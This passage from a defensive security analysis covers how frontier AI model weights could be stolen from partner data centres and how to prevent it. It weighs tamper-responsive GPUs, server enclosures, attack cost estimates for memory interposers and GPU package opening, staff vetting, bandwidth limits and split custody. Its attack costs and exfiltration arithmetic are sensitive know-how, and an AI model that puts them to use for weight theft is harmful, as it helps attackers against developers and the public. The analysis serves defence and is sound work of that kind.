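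Someone could then open the GPU package without triggering the module's sensors, which cover only the module's own enclosure. Even if another alarm made the module erase its key, the weights would stay in the HBM and the model would keep running. The module does not solve the problem of forged attestation either, since it would release the key for any request that passed the developer's checks.

RAND's proposed SL5 device avoids this problem by keeping the weights, and the circuits that compute with them, inside the protected enclosure. Such an enclosure must be able to erase much more data than a key.

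### How long it would take to erase the weights

Suppose a B300 had an intrusion sensor and responded by overwriting all its HBM. The GPU has 288 GB of memory and a bandwidth of about 8 TB per second, so the shortest possible time is

288 GB ÷ 8,000 GB per second = 0.036 seconds, or 36 milliseconds.

This is at least 36 times as long as the 4770 takes. At Rubin's bandwidth of 22 TB per second, erasing the same amount of memory would take about 13 milliseconds. Real erasure would take longer, because memory rarely reaches its full speed and the GPU would first have to stop its current work.

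Thirty-six milliseconds is still short compared with the time it takes to drill through a case. The bigger difficulty is that the GPU's memory controllers, clock and power supply have to keep working after the intrusion starts, and the operator could cut the power first. Capacitors could store the roughly 43 joules that a GPU uses in 36 milliseconds at 1,200 W, but for a server with eight GPUs they would have to deliver 9.6 kW. An attacker might also use fault injection to stop the GPU from responding to the alarm.

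If the overwriting failed because the power was off, the HBM would lose its contents anyway, but more slowly and less predictably.

Encrypting the HBM would make erasure much easier, because the GPU could destroy a 32-byte key instead of overwriting 288 GB. A small circuit with its own battery could destroy the key even if the rest of the GPU had stopped, much as IBM's card does now. The compute cores and their caches would still hold plaintext, but only for a small part of the model at any moment. A developer who wants a tamper-responsive GPU should ask for HBM encryption first.

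### Enclosures around a board, server or rack

A developer could also put a protective enclosure around an unmodified GPU. *Technical Options* develops this idea as part of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a proposal to add to AI hardware a processor that checks how the accelerator is being used and a secure enclosure that stops the owner from interfering with the check. FlexHEG is meant to let AI developers prove that they are following a regulation or treaty, but the enclosure could also protect weights.

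The proposal includes tamper-evident enclosures, which show that someone has opened them, and tamper-responsive ones, which also react. Evidence may be enough for a treaty, because inspectors can find a broken enclosure and the country can face consequences. It is much less useful against weight theft, since the thief may have copied the model months before an inspector arrives. A developer would need a tamper response to prevent the theft.

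The size of the enclosure determines which attacks it could detect:

| Enclosure around | Attacks it could detect | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| GPU package | Opening the package to reach the HBM or identity key | The CPU, server memory and all external links |
| Accelerator board | The above, and probes on the board's wiring | The CPU and server memory, if they are on another board |
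| Whole server | The above, and interposers on server memory | Links to other servers |
| Rack | The above, and taps on links between its servers | Links that leave the rack |

An enclosure must surround the whole server to protect reliably against the cheap attacks on server memory, such as DDRop and TEE.fail. An enclosure around the GPU alone would protect its HBM, but the operator could still steal the CPU's attestation key.

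The enclosure only works if someone the developer trusts inspects and seals the server before the operator can tamper with it. The enclosure also needs its own identity key, and the developer's key service has to check a signature made with that key. Otherwise, the operator could forge the CPU's evidence on an unprotected machine and receive the weights there.

#### Getting heat and cables through the wall

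A thin enclosure could fit between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to conduct heat extremely well. A larger enclosure could contain the cooling plate too, which means that air or liquid has to cross the wall. *Technical Options* suggests several ways to do this:

- **Air** could flow through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path inside, while radio sensors detect changes in the foam's shape.
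- **Liquid** could enter through pipes with a similar protective layer.
- **A closed loop** could keep the coolant inside and pass its heat to a second liquid at the wall, so no coolant would have to cross.

The closed loop looks the most secure because it needs no opening for coolant, and the payment-terminal attack shows that even small openings can be a risk. However, the closed loop adds equipment that can fail inside the enclosure, and for a rack of 72 B200s it would have to remove at least 86 kW of heat.

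Cables are a smaller problem on Blackwell, because the GPU can encrypt its PCIe and NVLink traffic. An attacker can still measure changes in power consumption at the power cable, and a tamper mesh would not prevent this. Strong metal cabinets are not always tamper-responsive. For example, the shielded racks that Thiergart and colleagues require against emanations do not erase anything.

#### Repairs and false alarms

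Opening an enclosure for repairs weakens its protection, because the developer then has to trust whoever opened and resealed it. Larger enclosures need to be opened more often. If 5% of GPUs fail each year, independently of one another, a server with eight GPUs has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of getting through the year without a failure, while a rack of 72 GPUs has about a 2.5% chance (0.95⁷²).

Spare GPUs inside the enclosure would help. If the model needed only 64 of the 72 GPUs, the rack would have about a 99% chance of still having enough working ones after a year. Over three years, around 10 GPUs would fail, so eight spares would probably not be enough. Pumps, power supplies and CPUs can fail too. *Technical Options* notes that spares suit the NVL72, where GPUs connect through central switches, better than a grid like Google's, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

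The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. A site with 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 enclosed servers would have about one false alarm a month if each enclosure averaged one per century. If the alarm only erased the weights, the developer would have to inspect the server and load the model again. If it destroyed the GPUs in that server, the site would lose about 100 GPUs a year, or 1% of its stock.

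Some flexHEG designs destroy or permanently disable the accelerator, for example with a voltage surge, to stop an owner who breaks the enclosure from using the chip without restrictions. For a developer who only wants to protect weights, it is enough that the server erases the weights and its keys, and then stays off the approved list until someone has inspected it. *Technical Options* also proposes that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that a missing signal prompts an investigation.

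A cheaper design needs no battery. The enclosure's wall contains a physically unclonable function, a structure whose tiny electrical irregularities produce a secret key. Damaging the wall changes the irregularities, so the device can no longer recreate the key. However, this process can take seconds, and losing the key does not erase plaintext weights already in HBM, so a running GPU would still need active sensors.

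#### What companies have built

The closest product to a protected AI server is the ENFORCER from Private Machines. NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) describes the ENFORCER R1 as a Level 4 enclosure that immediately erases the module's keys when someone tampers with it. HashiCorp's partner page *Private Machines* promotes another model, the SRX1, as the first "cloud-ready server" with a Level 4 certificate. These products show that a company can put a certified enclosure around a whole computer. But the R1's version names match those of small Supermicro server boards with low-power processors, so the R1 doesn't show that the same enclosure could cool a rack of GPUs.

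Private Machines has continued to develop the product. In September 2025, a successor was waiting for NIST's FIPS 140-3 review, according to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R2* (2025), an entry on a site that tracks security certificates.

FlexHEG is at an earlier stage. *Technical Options* mentions a prototype that measures an accelerator's power consumption, but it lists the secure enclosure as future work, and the first version it proposes is only tamper-evident. Researchers have tested radio sensing on a separate prototype, but so far only against metal probes.

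Building protection into the chip would take longer than adding an enclosure. *Technical Options* estimates very roughly that chip makers would need one to four years to add flexHEG features to all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A developer choosing a partner site now should therefore assume that its GPUs will have no tamper response, and treat any server enclosure as a new product that needs independent physical testing.

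## Comparing the cost of a physical attack with the value of the weights

A chip maker can reasonably leave an attack out of scope if it costs more than the attacker would gain. Defences raise the price of every chip, and few thieves would spend $10 million to steal something they could sell for $1 million. Gu and colleagues call attacks on the GPU package "technically challenging and risky". This is largely an argument about cost, since difficult work needs expensive specialists and risky work can ruin chips. Whether it holds for frontier weights depends on how much they are worth to a particular attacker.

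### The inequality

An attacker who cares only about money should go ahead if

*p* × *V* > *C* + *q* × *F*

- ***p*** is the chance that the attack produces usable weights.
- ***V*** is what the weights are worth to this attacker, after the cost of running the model and compared with the next-best way of getting a similar one.
- ***C*** is the cost of the attempt, including equipment, staff and ruined chips.
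- ***q*** is the chance that someone detects the attack and traces it to the attacker.
- ***F*** is the penalty, such as damages, lost customers or sanctions.

A developer can reasonably exclude an attack if its expected gain is smaller than its expected cost for every attacker the developer has to stop. Dividing the expected cost by *V*, the value of the weights, gives the break-even chance of success. If the weights are worth $100 million, the attempt costs $5 million and there is a 10% chance of a $50 million penalty, the expected cost is $10 million, so the attacker needs better than a 10% chance of success.

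### What frontier weights are worth in 2026

The simplest estimate of the weights' value is the cost of training the model again. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. By July 2026, the most expensive training run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The older figures in RAND's 2024 report, $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, are now too low to use. A fair guess for a current frontier model is $500 million.

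That covers only the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that final runs took about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12% and 23%. The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. If the same shares apply to a $500 million run, computing for the run and the research behind it cost between $2.2 billion and $5 billion. That excludes salaries. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4.

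A thief would not save all of this. The weights are one finished model and don't include the records of failed experiments that would help in building the next. Even without stealing the weights, a company that is behind can skip much of the exploration by copying what worked for the leaders, which Denain and Wu suggest could cut the cost to a fraction of the original. The most time a thief can save is the time it would have taken to catch up.

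Revenue gives another estimate of what the weights are worth to a thief. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about half of it in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Very little of that would go to a thief, because customers also pay for reliability, support and a supplier they can sue. A thief would also have to pay for computing. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reported that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on it in the second quarter, against revenue of $11.6 billion. If a thief earned 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate for six months, or $336 million, and spent the same share of revenue on computing as Anthropic did, about $170 million would be left.

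Anthropic's market value was above $1 trillion when it went public on November 19, and briefly above $2 trillion (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion*). The weights are worth far less than that, since investors were also buying the company's staff, customers, computing contracts and all its future models.

Anthropic's own behaviour may be better evidence of what its weights are worth. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has put off pretraining its next model from November to January, partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights". Anthropic's prospectus also disclosed a delay of more than a month to guard against weight theft, probably the same delay. Nobody has published what the delay costs. If starting six weeks late loses Anthropic even 5% of six weeks' revenue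 at the third-quarter rate, the cost is about $390 million. Some of that pays for alignment work, and the company's motives aren't purely financial, but it probably wouldn't accept a cost that large to protect weights worth only $10 million.

Perhaps none of these figures is right for a state. Thiergart and colleagues expect the economic value of frontier models to come increasingly from automated research inside the company and less from selling access, and a state could use a stolen copy for the same research. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), compares how AI will reshape policy with how nuclear weapons reshaped geopolitics. Amodei sells AI and was arguing for legislation, so his comparison can't serve as a valuation, but a government that believed it would be unlikely to rely on a market price. RAND's strongest attackers can spend up to $1 billion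 on one operation, so $1 billion is a sensible minimum for what a top-priority target is worth to them.

### How quickly the weights lose value

Stolen weights stay the same while competing models improve. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of its rivals but warned that the lead "could be fleeting". Anthropic's revenue grew by almost 150% between the first and second quarters, then by 45% in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown mostly to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with those of OpenAI and others, although seasonal demand may have contributed. A lead in model quality can apparently lose much of its commercial value within a few months.

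Suppose the value of a model's weights halves every six months. A model worth $500 million today would be worth $125 million after a year in the laboratory and about $31 million after two. A developer could therefore reduce the incentive to steal by sending partners only models it is about to replace.

The fall in the weights' value over time protects them less than simple arithmetic implies, because the same generation of GPUs stays in use through several model releases. An attacker can spend a year practising on GPUs that hold no weights, then steal the newest model when it arrives. A model's value for misuse also falls more slowly than its commercial value. A model that can help someone attack a power grid keeps that ability when a better model comes out. An openly available model with the same ability would remove the reason to steal it. RAND similarly points out that once weights are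 published, there is no value in securing particular copies.

### What the attacks cost

The cheapest interposers cost less than a good laptop, but parts are a small share of an attacker's budget. The estimates below are planning assumptions. They assume that an engineer costs $300,000 a year and a GPU costs $40,000. The GPU price is consistent with the "tens of thousands of dollars" in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

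| Attack | Equipment | Staff | Practice machines and ruined chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interposer on server memory, from a published design | Up to $1,000 | Two engineers for three months: $150,000 | One server: $30,000 | About $180,000 |
| Fault injection to extract a GPU's identity key | $200,000 | Five engineers for a year: $1.5 million | 20 GPUs: $800,000 | $2.5 million |
| Opening GPU packages to read the HBM | $3 million | Ten specialists for a year: $3 million | 160 GPUs: $6.4 million | $12.4 million |

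The totals could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and they are least reliable for the two attacks on the GPU, which nobody has publicly demonstrated. An operator that already has a repair laboratory and a stock of GPUs would pay less, and anyone can rent time on chip-analysis machines instead of buying them.

Even so, the first and last rows differ enough to matter. A criminal group with the $1 million budget that RAND assigns to OC3 could afford the memory attack several times over. Opening packages would cost slightly more than the $10 million budget of a standard state operation.

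The thief also has to run the stolen model. RAND says this requires computing power and the model's architecture, which it thinks a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. Sixteen GPUs at $40,000 each would cost $640,000, which anyone who could pay for the theft could also afford.

### A worked example: 16 GPUs

The figure of 160 GPUs comes from an illustrative example in which a model's weights are split across 16 GPUs, with a different share on each. An operator opens the packages to read the HBM. Each attempt destroys the GPU and has a 10% chance of recovering its share, so each share takes 10 attempts on average.

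With a 10% chance, the operator needs ten attempts on average to recover one share. For 16 shares:

16 × 10 = 160 chips

160 × $40,000 = $6.4 million

The operator might be lucky or unlucky. To have a 95% chance of finishing, it should budget for about 230 chips, or $9.2 million. The result also depends heavily on the 10%, which is a guess:

| Chance of reading each package | Chips expected | Cost |
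|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | $64 million |
| 10% | 160 | $6.4 million |
| 50% | 32 | $1.3 million |

RAND warns that, for some designs, a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. If so, the figures in the 10% row would fall to 40 chips and $1.6 million.

One of the calculation's three assumptions is that attempts are independent. In practice, a team learns from its failures, so later attempts should go better and the total cost should fall. But the method may not work on this chip at all, in which case every attempt will fail. The 10% would then be the attacker's estimate of the chance that the method works, rather than the success rate of each attempt.

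This also assumes that the operator knows which part of the model is on which GPU and how the parts fit together. An operator that uses common model-serving software could probably work this out. A developer could make the parts harder to combine by changing the layout each time the model is loaded.

The assumption that a developer can do most about is the supply of replacement copies. After a failure, the operator needs the same share of the weights on another chip, so it has to have another running copy of the model or get the key service to approve one. With five copies, the chance of recovering all 16 shares is

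(1 − 0.9⁵)¹⁶

which is less than one in a million. With 50 copies it is about 92%. A small deployment with a strict limit on reloading is therefore much safer against this attack than a large one, where dozens of copies run at once and GPUs fail every week for innocent reasons.

### Penalties, reused methods and states

With these costs, the inequality gives very different results for different attackers. The results again rest on assumed values and penalties. They assume that the repair staff sell the weights for $20 million, that the rival saves the cost of a training run, and that the rival and the cloud company each face a 10% chance of getting caught, which would cost the rival $500 million and the cloud company $10 billion.

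| Attacker and method | Value of the weights | Cost of the attempt | Expected penalty | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair staff, memory interposer | $20 million | $0.18 million | $1 million | 6% |
| Rival AI company, opening packages | $500 million | $12.4 million | $50 million | 12% |
| Large cloud company, opening packages | $500 million | $12.4 million | $1 billion | None: the penalty exceeds the value |
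| State, opening packages | $1 billion | $12.4 million | $0 | 1.2% |

The cloud company stays honest mainly because of what it would lose if caught, and the difficulty of opening a package matters little. Doubling the cost of the attempt raises the rival's break-even chance from 12% to 15%, but removing the penalty lowers it to 2.5%. The penalty's effect depends on *q*, the chance of getting caught. If the cloud company's managers thought *q* was 0.1%, the expected penalty would shrink to $10 million and the break-even chance would be about 4%. A developer would probably deter most companies more by improving detection than by using a chip that is twice as hard to open.

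The inequality also treats each theft as a separate project, although much of the cost goes into developing a method the attacker can reuse. In the example, the laboratory and the specialists account for $6 million of the $12.4 million. If the attacker spreads that $6 million over ten thefts, the average cost per theft falls to $7 million. Key extraction benefits more from reuse, because each further key might cost only one GPU. Ten keys would average about $290,000 each. An attacker who builds a published interposer pays nothing for the original research.

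The inequality describes states least well. A government doesn't need a profit and may want the weights to keep up with a rival or study its weaknesses. It may also face no penalty it takes seriously. Opening packages would cost $12.4 million, little more than 1% of the largest budget in RAND's scale, so the expense would not stop a state that could make the method work.

The attacker's profit is also a flawed test because it leaves out the losses to the developer and the public, and the public may have more at stake than either the attacker or the developer. Someone who steals the weights and posts them online earns nothing, so *V* is close to zero, yet the developer permanently loses the secrecy of the model and cannot withdraw it from people who misuse it. The developer should therefore pay to prevent some attacks that would be unprofitable for the attacker.

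On these numbers, excluding package attacks is defensible if the attackers are criminals or most companies, but the case for it is weak if they are states. Intel and AMD also exclude memory interposers, which isn't defensible on cost for frontier weights because $180,000 is tiny compared with every estimate of their value.

### Cheaper ways to get the model

A thief with $12.4 million would compare opening GPUs with everything else that money could buy. Physical attack may not be the weakest point.

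RAND's experts rated bribery far more promising for a criminal group than attacking protected hardware. A $1 million bribe is about a twelfth of the cost of opening chip packages, but it would have to go to someone who can release the key.

An attacker who breaks into the developer's network doesn't need to attack the partner's chips. The leading companies reportedly reach SL3 at best, which is not enough to stop even a standard state operation. A tool for breaking into a network can be as reusable as a method for opening a chip, and nobody has to enter the building to use it.

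Some model weights have leaked without any attack. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta's weights appeared online after it had shared them with outside researchers. Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked its model. A developer with weights at a partner site is in a similar situation.

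Distillation copies much of a model's ability without access to the weights. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) at $10 per million tokens, the collection would have cost about $260,000. The imitation is usually weaker than the original, and the developer can close the accounts when it notices. But a company that can buy most of the benefit for $260,000 should value the weights only for what they add beyond the imitation. This lowers *V* considerably for commercial rivals, but less for a state that wants the full model or for anyone who wants to remove its safeguards by retraining it.

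These alternatives are a good reason not to spend the whole security budget on chips, but they don't justify ignoring the hardware at a partner site. The site's operator can carry out the memory attack for less than anyone else, but would have to spend as much as any other intruder to break into the developer's network. If developers make their own networks much harder to enter and the partner's servers stay as they are, more attackers will find that attacking the hardware is the cheapest way to steal the weights.

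## Adding site and staff controls the chip does not provide

A developer cannot change which attacks NVIDIA, Intel and AMD exclude from scope, but it can use locks, escorts and records to make those attacks harder to carry out. These controls can help because an attacker has to open a server to fit a DDRop or TEE.fail interposer, and has to take a GPU away to open its package.

An ordinary security certificate is weak evidence that a partner has suitable controls. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that the most common standards were not designed for AI training sites. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) looks for gaps in the security of AI data centres and offers basic recommendations. For now, a developer has to write its own requirements into the contract.

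A developer would normally install the controls in the order below, starting with the cheapest.

| Control | Technician | Operator with a laboratory | Implant | State service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked, monitored racks | Records every visit | Weak if the operator has the keys | Hinders additions after delivery | Delays covert entry |
| Escorts and two-person work | Strong | Strong only if the escort works for someone else | Helps only if the escort recognises the part | Forces the service to recruit two people |
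| Staff vetting | Moderate | No help against management | No help | Moderate, against recruitment |
| Custody of spares and failed parts | Stops parts from leaving unnoticed | Exposes unusual losses | Protects replacement parts | Exposes unusual losses |
| Shielding | Little use | Little use, as the operator is inside | Can block a radio transmitter | Strong against receivers outside |
| Limits on outbound data | Slows theft over the network | Weak if the operator controls the limit | Slows theft of weights, but not of a key | Slows theft over the network |

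### Locks, escorts and vetting

A locked rack with a door sensor and a camera records every visit by a technician. These controls don't prevent an attack during a legitimate repair, because a DDRop interposer takes only minutes to install.

For stronger protection, Thiergart and colleagues base the building requirements in their draft SL5 Standard on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive for SCIFs, the rooms that hold its most sensitive information. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* describes how visitors to a SCIF give up their phones, armed guards protect the room, and staff regularly search it for devices left behind.

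The draft standard puts every system with network access to the weights in a "Red Zone", which has:

- walls, floor and ceiling that form a continuous, soundproofed barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them
- a mantrap at every entrance, meaning a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from following an authorised person inside
- alarms on the entrances and motion sensors within
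- no wireless devices, and no cameras or microphones for conferencing.

Under ICD 705 rules, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or 15 minutes if it is in approved containers. A running AI server is closer to the first case because its weights are in plaintext. Even five minutes may be long enough to install an interposer, so the door sensor should also make the developer's key service suspend the server.

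Only people with the draft's highest clearance may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two of them must be there at all times. Everyone else, including vendors, needs a continuous escort, and the site logs what they do. This would normally include a partner's repair technician. The escort has to understand the work, because a guard who can't tell an interposer from a memory module could watch the whole attack without realising it. The escort should have photographs of the unaltered server and a list of the parts that each job requires.

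Requiring two people for each repair makes bribery harder, but how much harder depends on the number of repairs. Suppose a state has recruited two of a site's 20 technicians, and a computer assigns a random pair to each job. There are 190 possible pairs, so the two recruits have about a 0.5% chance of being assigned to any particular job together. The chance that they work together at least once is about 65% over 200 jobs and about 5% over ten. A site can therefore reduce the risk a lot by leaving failed GPUs in place and repairing them in batches. It can reduce the risk further by pairing a partner's technician with someone from the developer, because two recruits at the same company would then never be alone with a server.

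Two dishonest people can defeat a two-person rule, so the rule depends on vetting staff. IANA's *KSK Personnel Security Policy*, which covers the staff who look after the master key for the internet's domain name system, states that two-person integrity and dual control rely on successful personnel security.

Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the US government's background-check form. For the top two levels, the company also interviews applicants and their references. Staff at SenL-3 and above have to report foreign contacts, and those at SenL-4 and above also have to report travel. Staff at SenL-5 accept restrictions on what they do after leaving, and the company screens them again every 13 months.

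The vetting is hardest to apply where a developer may need it most. The draft leaves open how to screen foreign citizens and staff in other countries to an equivalent standard, and whether companies can do the required monitoring in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. At a foreign partner site, there may be no equivalent way to screen most technicians, and they work for another company. The developer should assume it can't vet them properly and should have its own staff escort them.

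### Custody of parts and shielding

The developer should list every GPU, memory module and disk by serial number. Spares should stay in a locked store under the same rules as the racks, and failed parts should stay on site until two people have watched them being destroyed. Keeping failed parts may cost money, because a manufacturer might refuse to replace a GPU it cannot examine. If a site has 800 GPUs, 5% fail each year and each costs $40,000, replacing the failed ones without a warranty would cost $1.6 million a year.

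Custody rules also help against an operator with a laboratory. In the earlier example, an operator ruined 160 GPUs to read a whole model from HBM. That site would normally have about 40 GPU failures a year, so 160 would stand out if the operator had to account for every failed GPU. The rules help much less against key extraction, which may need only one approved chip.

Shielding contains a machine's emanations. The draft requires shielded racks for systems that process the most sensitive models. These racks must reduce signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels, which cuts the signals' power by a factor of ten billion. Red Zones also need shielded walls and separate power conditioning, so that nobody can learn anything from the power line.

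Shah and Feldman (2026) warn in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that American and Chinese companies already rent space in the same colocation buildings, where tenants share electricity, cooling and network connections. A hostile tenant could plant a listening device nearby or alter someone else's hardware. The draft SL5 Standard leaves open how to isolate shared power and cooling, and whether racks need the full 100 decibels.

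A developer aiming for SL3 can reasonably leave shielding until last, because RAND's experts judged that criminal groups were unlikely to succeed with side-channel attacks. Shielding also doesn't protect against a recorder that someone leaves inside the rack and collects later.

### The air gap and the outbound limit

The draft SL5 Standard prohibits any connection between the SL5 Network and outside networks, a separation known as an air gap. Within that network, the systems that use the weights directly sit in a Weight Enclave, which runs only software that staff have tested and signed. Each enclave must fit in one building. Links between buildings pass through two encryption devices in series, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

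This arrangement suits an AI company that uses a model for its own research. A partner that wants to sell answers to outside customers cannot adopt it, because the answers have to leave the enclave. That partner can still adopt the draft's other main network control, a hardware limit on how much data leaves the enclave each second.

The limit works because a model is much larger than its answers. Suppose the weights take up 1 TB and the outbound link carries 1 Mbit per second:

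8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days.

The link would be full day and night for those three months, giving the developer time to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses such limits. It also recommends requiring every outgoing message to match an incoming request, so that malicious software inside the server cannot start a transfer by itself.

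Thiergart and colleagues do not set a figure for the bandwidth limit, since the right one depends on the model's size, the attacker, and the amount of legitimate traffic. At four bytes per token, 1 Mbit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for some 600 people who each receive 50 tokens a second. A service with 60,000 simultaneous users would need 100 times the bandwidth, and a thief who could use all of it could steal the model in less than a day. The developer can save some bandwidth by deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before sending the answer.

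Ninety-three days is also an upper estimate, because a thief can make the file smaller. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends strict upload limits as one of the simplest defences, but compression shortens the delay they cause. If the thief compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, the transfer would take 23 days. If a quarter of the weights were also enough to be dangerous, as RAND warns they might be, the transfer would take six days.

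The limit does not protect against key theft, because a 256-bit decryption key would pass through the same link in about a quarter of a millisecond. The operator normally keeps the encrypted weights file on ordinary disks outside the enclave, so the developer should put that file behind the limit too.

The limit also does not affect someone who carries the weights out. A person who copies 1 TB to a small drive and walks out of the building in ten minutes moves data at 13 Gbit per second, more than 13,000 times as fast as the link. Blocking ports, counting drives and searching people at the exit could stop this. But a search would probably miss a stolen key, which the thief could write on a slip of paper as 64 characters.

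These requirements are still largely untested together. MATS, an AI safety research programme, says Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier AI companies.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

The inference data centre that RAND proposed in August 2026 has restrictions like these built in from the start. It relies on three main techniques:

- **Partitioning** divides the facility into separate systems, so an attacker who takes over the one that receives requests has not yet reached the weights.
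- **Data diodes** are links that physically carry data in only one direction.
- **Formal verification** is a mathematical proof that a design follows its specification. RAND uses it for the protocols that move data between partitions and for other critical components.

Each technique leaves gaps that physical security must cover. A diode does not limit how much data flows in the permitted direction, so the outgoing diode still needs a data cap. A proof about a circuit's design does not cover an extra part that someone has soldered to the board. RAND therefore restricts physical access to the site.

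In their slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) explain the reasoning behind a very similar set of choices. They started from the losses that an AI data centre must avoid, then removed every process and feature it could do without. This left a site with intermittent service, fixed software, no networking, few staff and restricted deliveries. Restricting deliveries gives an attacker fewer chances to bring in an implant, and keeping the staff small limits the number of people a state could recruit.

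Comer and Young conclude that the usual approach, adding security controls to a general-purpose facility, "has limited upside". This suggests that a partner's existing data centre may be hard to upgrade to SL5. Their conclusion is based on their experience of one design exercise, not on a comparison of working facilities, but it agrees with RAND's preference for a purpose-built site.

Commercial GPUs have no tamper response, so a site built with them today would have to protect them mainly by keeping people away. Unlike the tamperproof device in RAND's 2024 report, this approach protects the weights only as long as the building's guards and access rules keep attackers out.

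Fixed software is easier to audit and prove correct, but the site can't install a security fix quickly. A verifier with no outside connection also can't check online whether NVIDIA has revoked a GPU's certificate, so someone would have to bring in an updated revocation list.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make the design unsuitable for general use. It also calls for detailed design work and prototypes, so its claim that the technology is ready applies to the components and has not yet been tested at a working site.

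### When the partner may be the attacker

All these controls depend on the good faith of the people who apply them. At a partner site, the partner may own the locks, employ the guards and store the camera recordings. An operator planning to attack the hardware could follow every written procedure except during the attack.

The US government accredits sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), but the draft SL5 Standard gives that role to the company's chief security officer or the site's security manager. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance. It would provide less assurance at a partner site if the certifying officer worked for the partner.

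| Remedy | What it adds | What the developer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cage staffed by the developer | The developer controls who touches the servers | Its own staff, the partner's power and cooling, and the host government |
| Independent inspectors | Someone outside the partner checks the hardware | The inspectors, and the partner between visits |
| Split custody | No single organisation can release the key or open a rack | That the organisations will not conspire, and the hardware once the weights are loaded |
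| Remote monitoring | The developer learns quickly that something has changed | The sensors, the people who installed them and whoever responds |

#### A cage staffed by the developer

A cage is a locked, fenced area within a larger data hall. If the developer has the only keys and does its own repairs, the partner's technicians have no reason to go in, and the partner can't quietly move a server to its laboratory. This removes more of the partner's opportunities for attack than any other remedy.

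Staffing is the main expense. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or about ten full-time staff after allowing for holidays and training. At $150,000 each, they would cost $1.5 million a year, or 0.3% of the $500 million assumed for a frontier training run. A small site could manage with fewer if the developer sent staff only when a server needed work, but then the locks and alarms would have to protect the site until somebody arrived.

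The partner still controls everything outside the fence. It can measure the power going into the cage and get in through a floor or ceiling the fence does not cover. The draft SL5 Standard leaves open whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. When the partner itself is a suspect, a separate room with solid walls is the sensible minimum.

#### Independent inspectors

Inspectors are best at catching slow attacks. Suppose an inspector makes an unannounced visit to count the servers on one random day in each 90-day period. If the operator takes a server to a laboratory for 30 of those days, the inspector has a one-in-three chance of finding it missing. If someone fits an interposer for a single day, the chance that the visit falls on that day is about 1%.

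Arms control for AI faces a similar problem, because the country that hosts a data centre may be the one breaking the agreement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes requires them to build special verification hardware and install it there. As with tamper-evident enclosures, though, catching a violation afterwards is more useful for a treaty than for a developer.

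Government inspectors would have more authority than a private auditor. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the U.S. government must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to business decisions. Federal responsibility would help at American sites. Abroad, American inspectors would need the host government's permission, and the host's own inspectors might work for the state the developer fears.

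The contract should also require the partner to report security incidents, since the law may not. According to IAPS, most AI companies have no legal duty to report them, and OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker had acted alone.

#### Split custody

Split custody divides control between organisations. A rack can have two locks, with the partner holding one key and the developer the other. A key service can split the weight-decryption key between the developer and a third party, so that neither can release it alone. The draft SL5 Standard calls for two people to authorise critical operations on the weights, and suggests splitting cryptographic secrets to enforce this.

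NVIDIA describes a different division of control for models on a customer's premises. The developer controls the weights and source code, while the customer controls which inputs go in, where the outputs go and what operational data anyone may log or keep. This protects the customer's documents, but it could prevent the developer from seeing the outgoing traffic it needs to monitor. A reasonable compromise is a developer-controlled rate limiter that counts bytes without reading them, placed before the point where the customer takes over.

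Like keeping the key in a hardware security module, dividing it does not protect weights that a server has already loaded.

#### Remote monitoring

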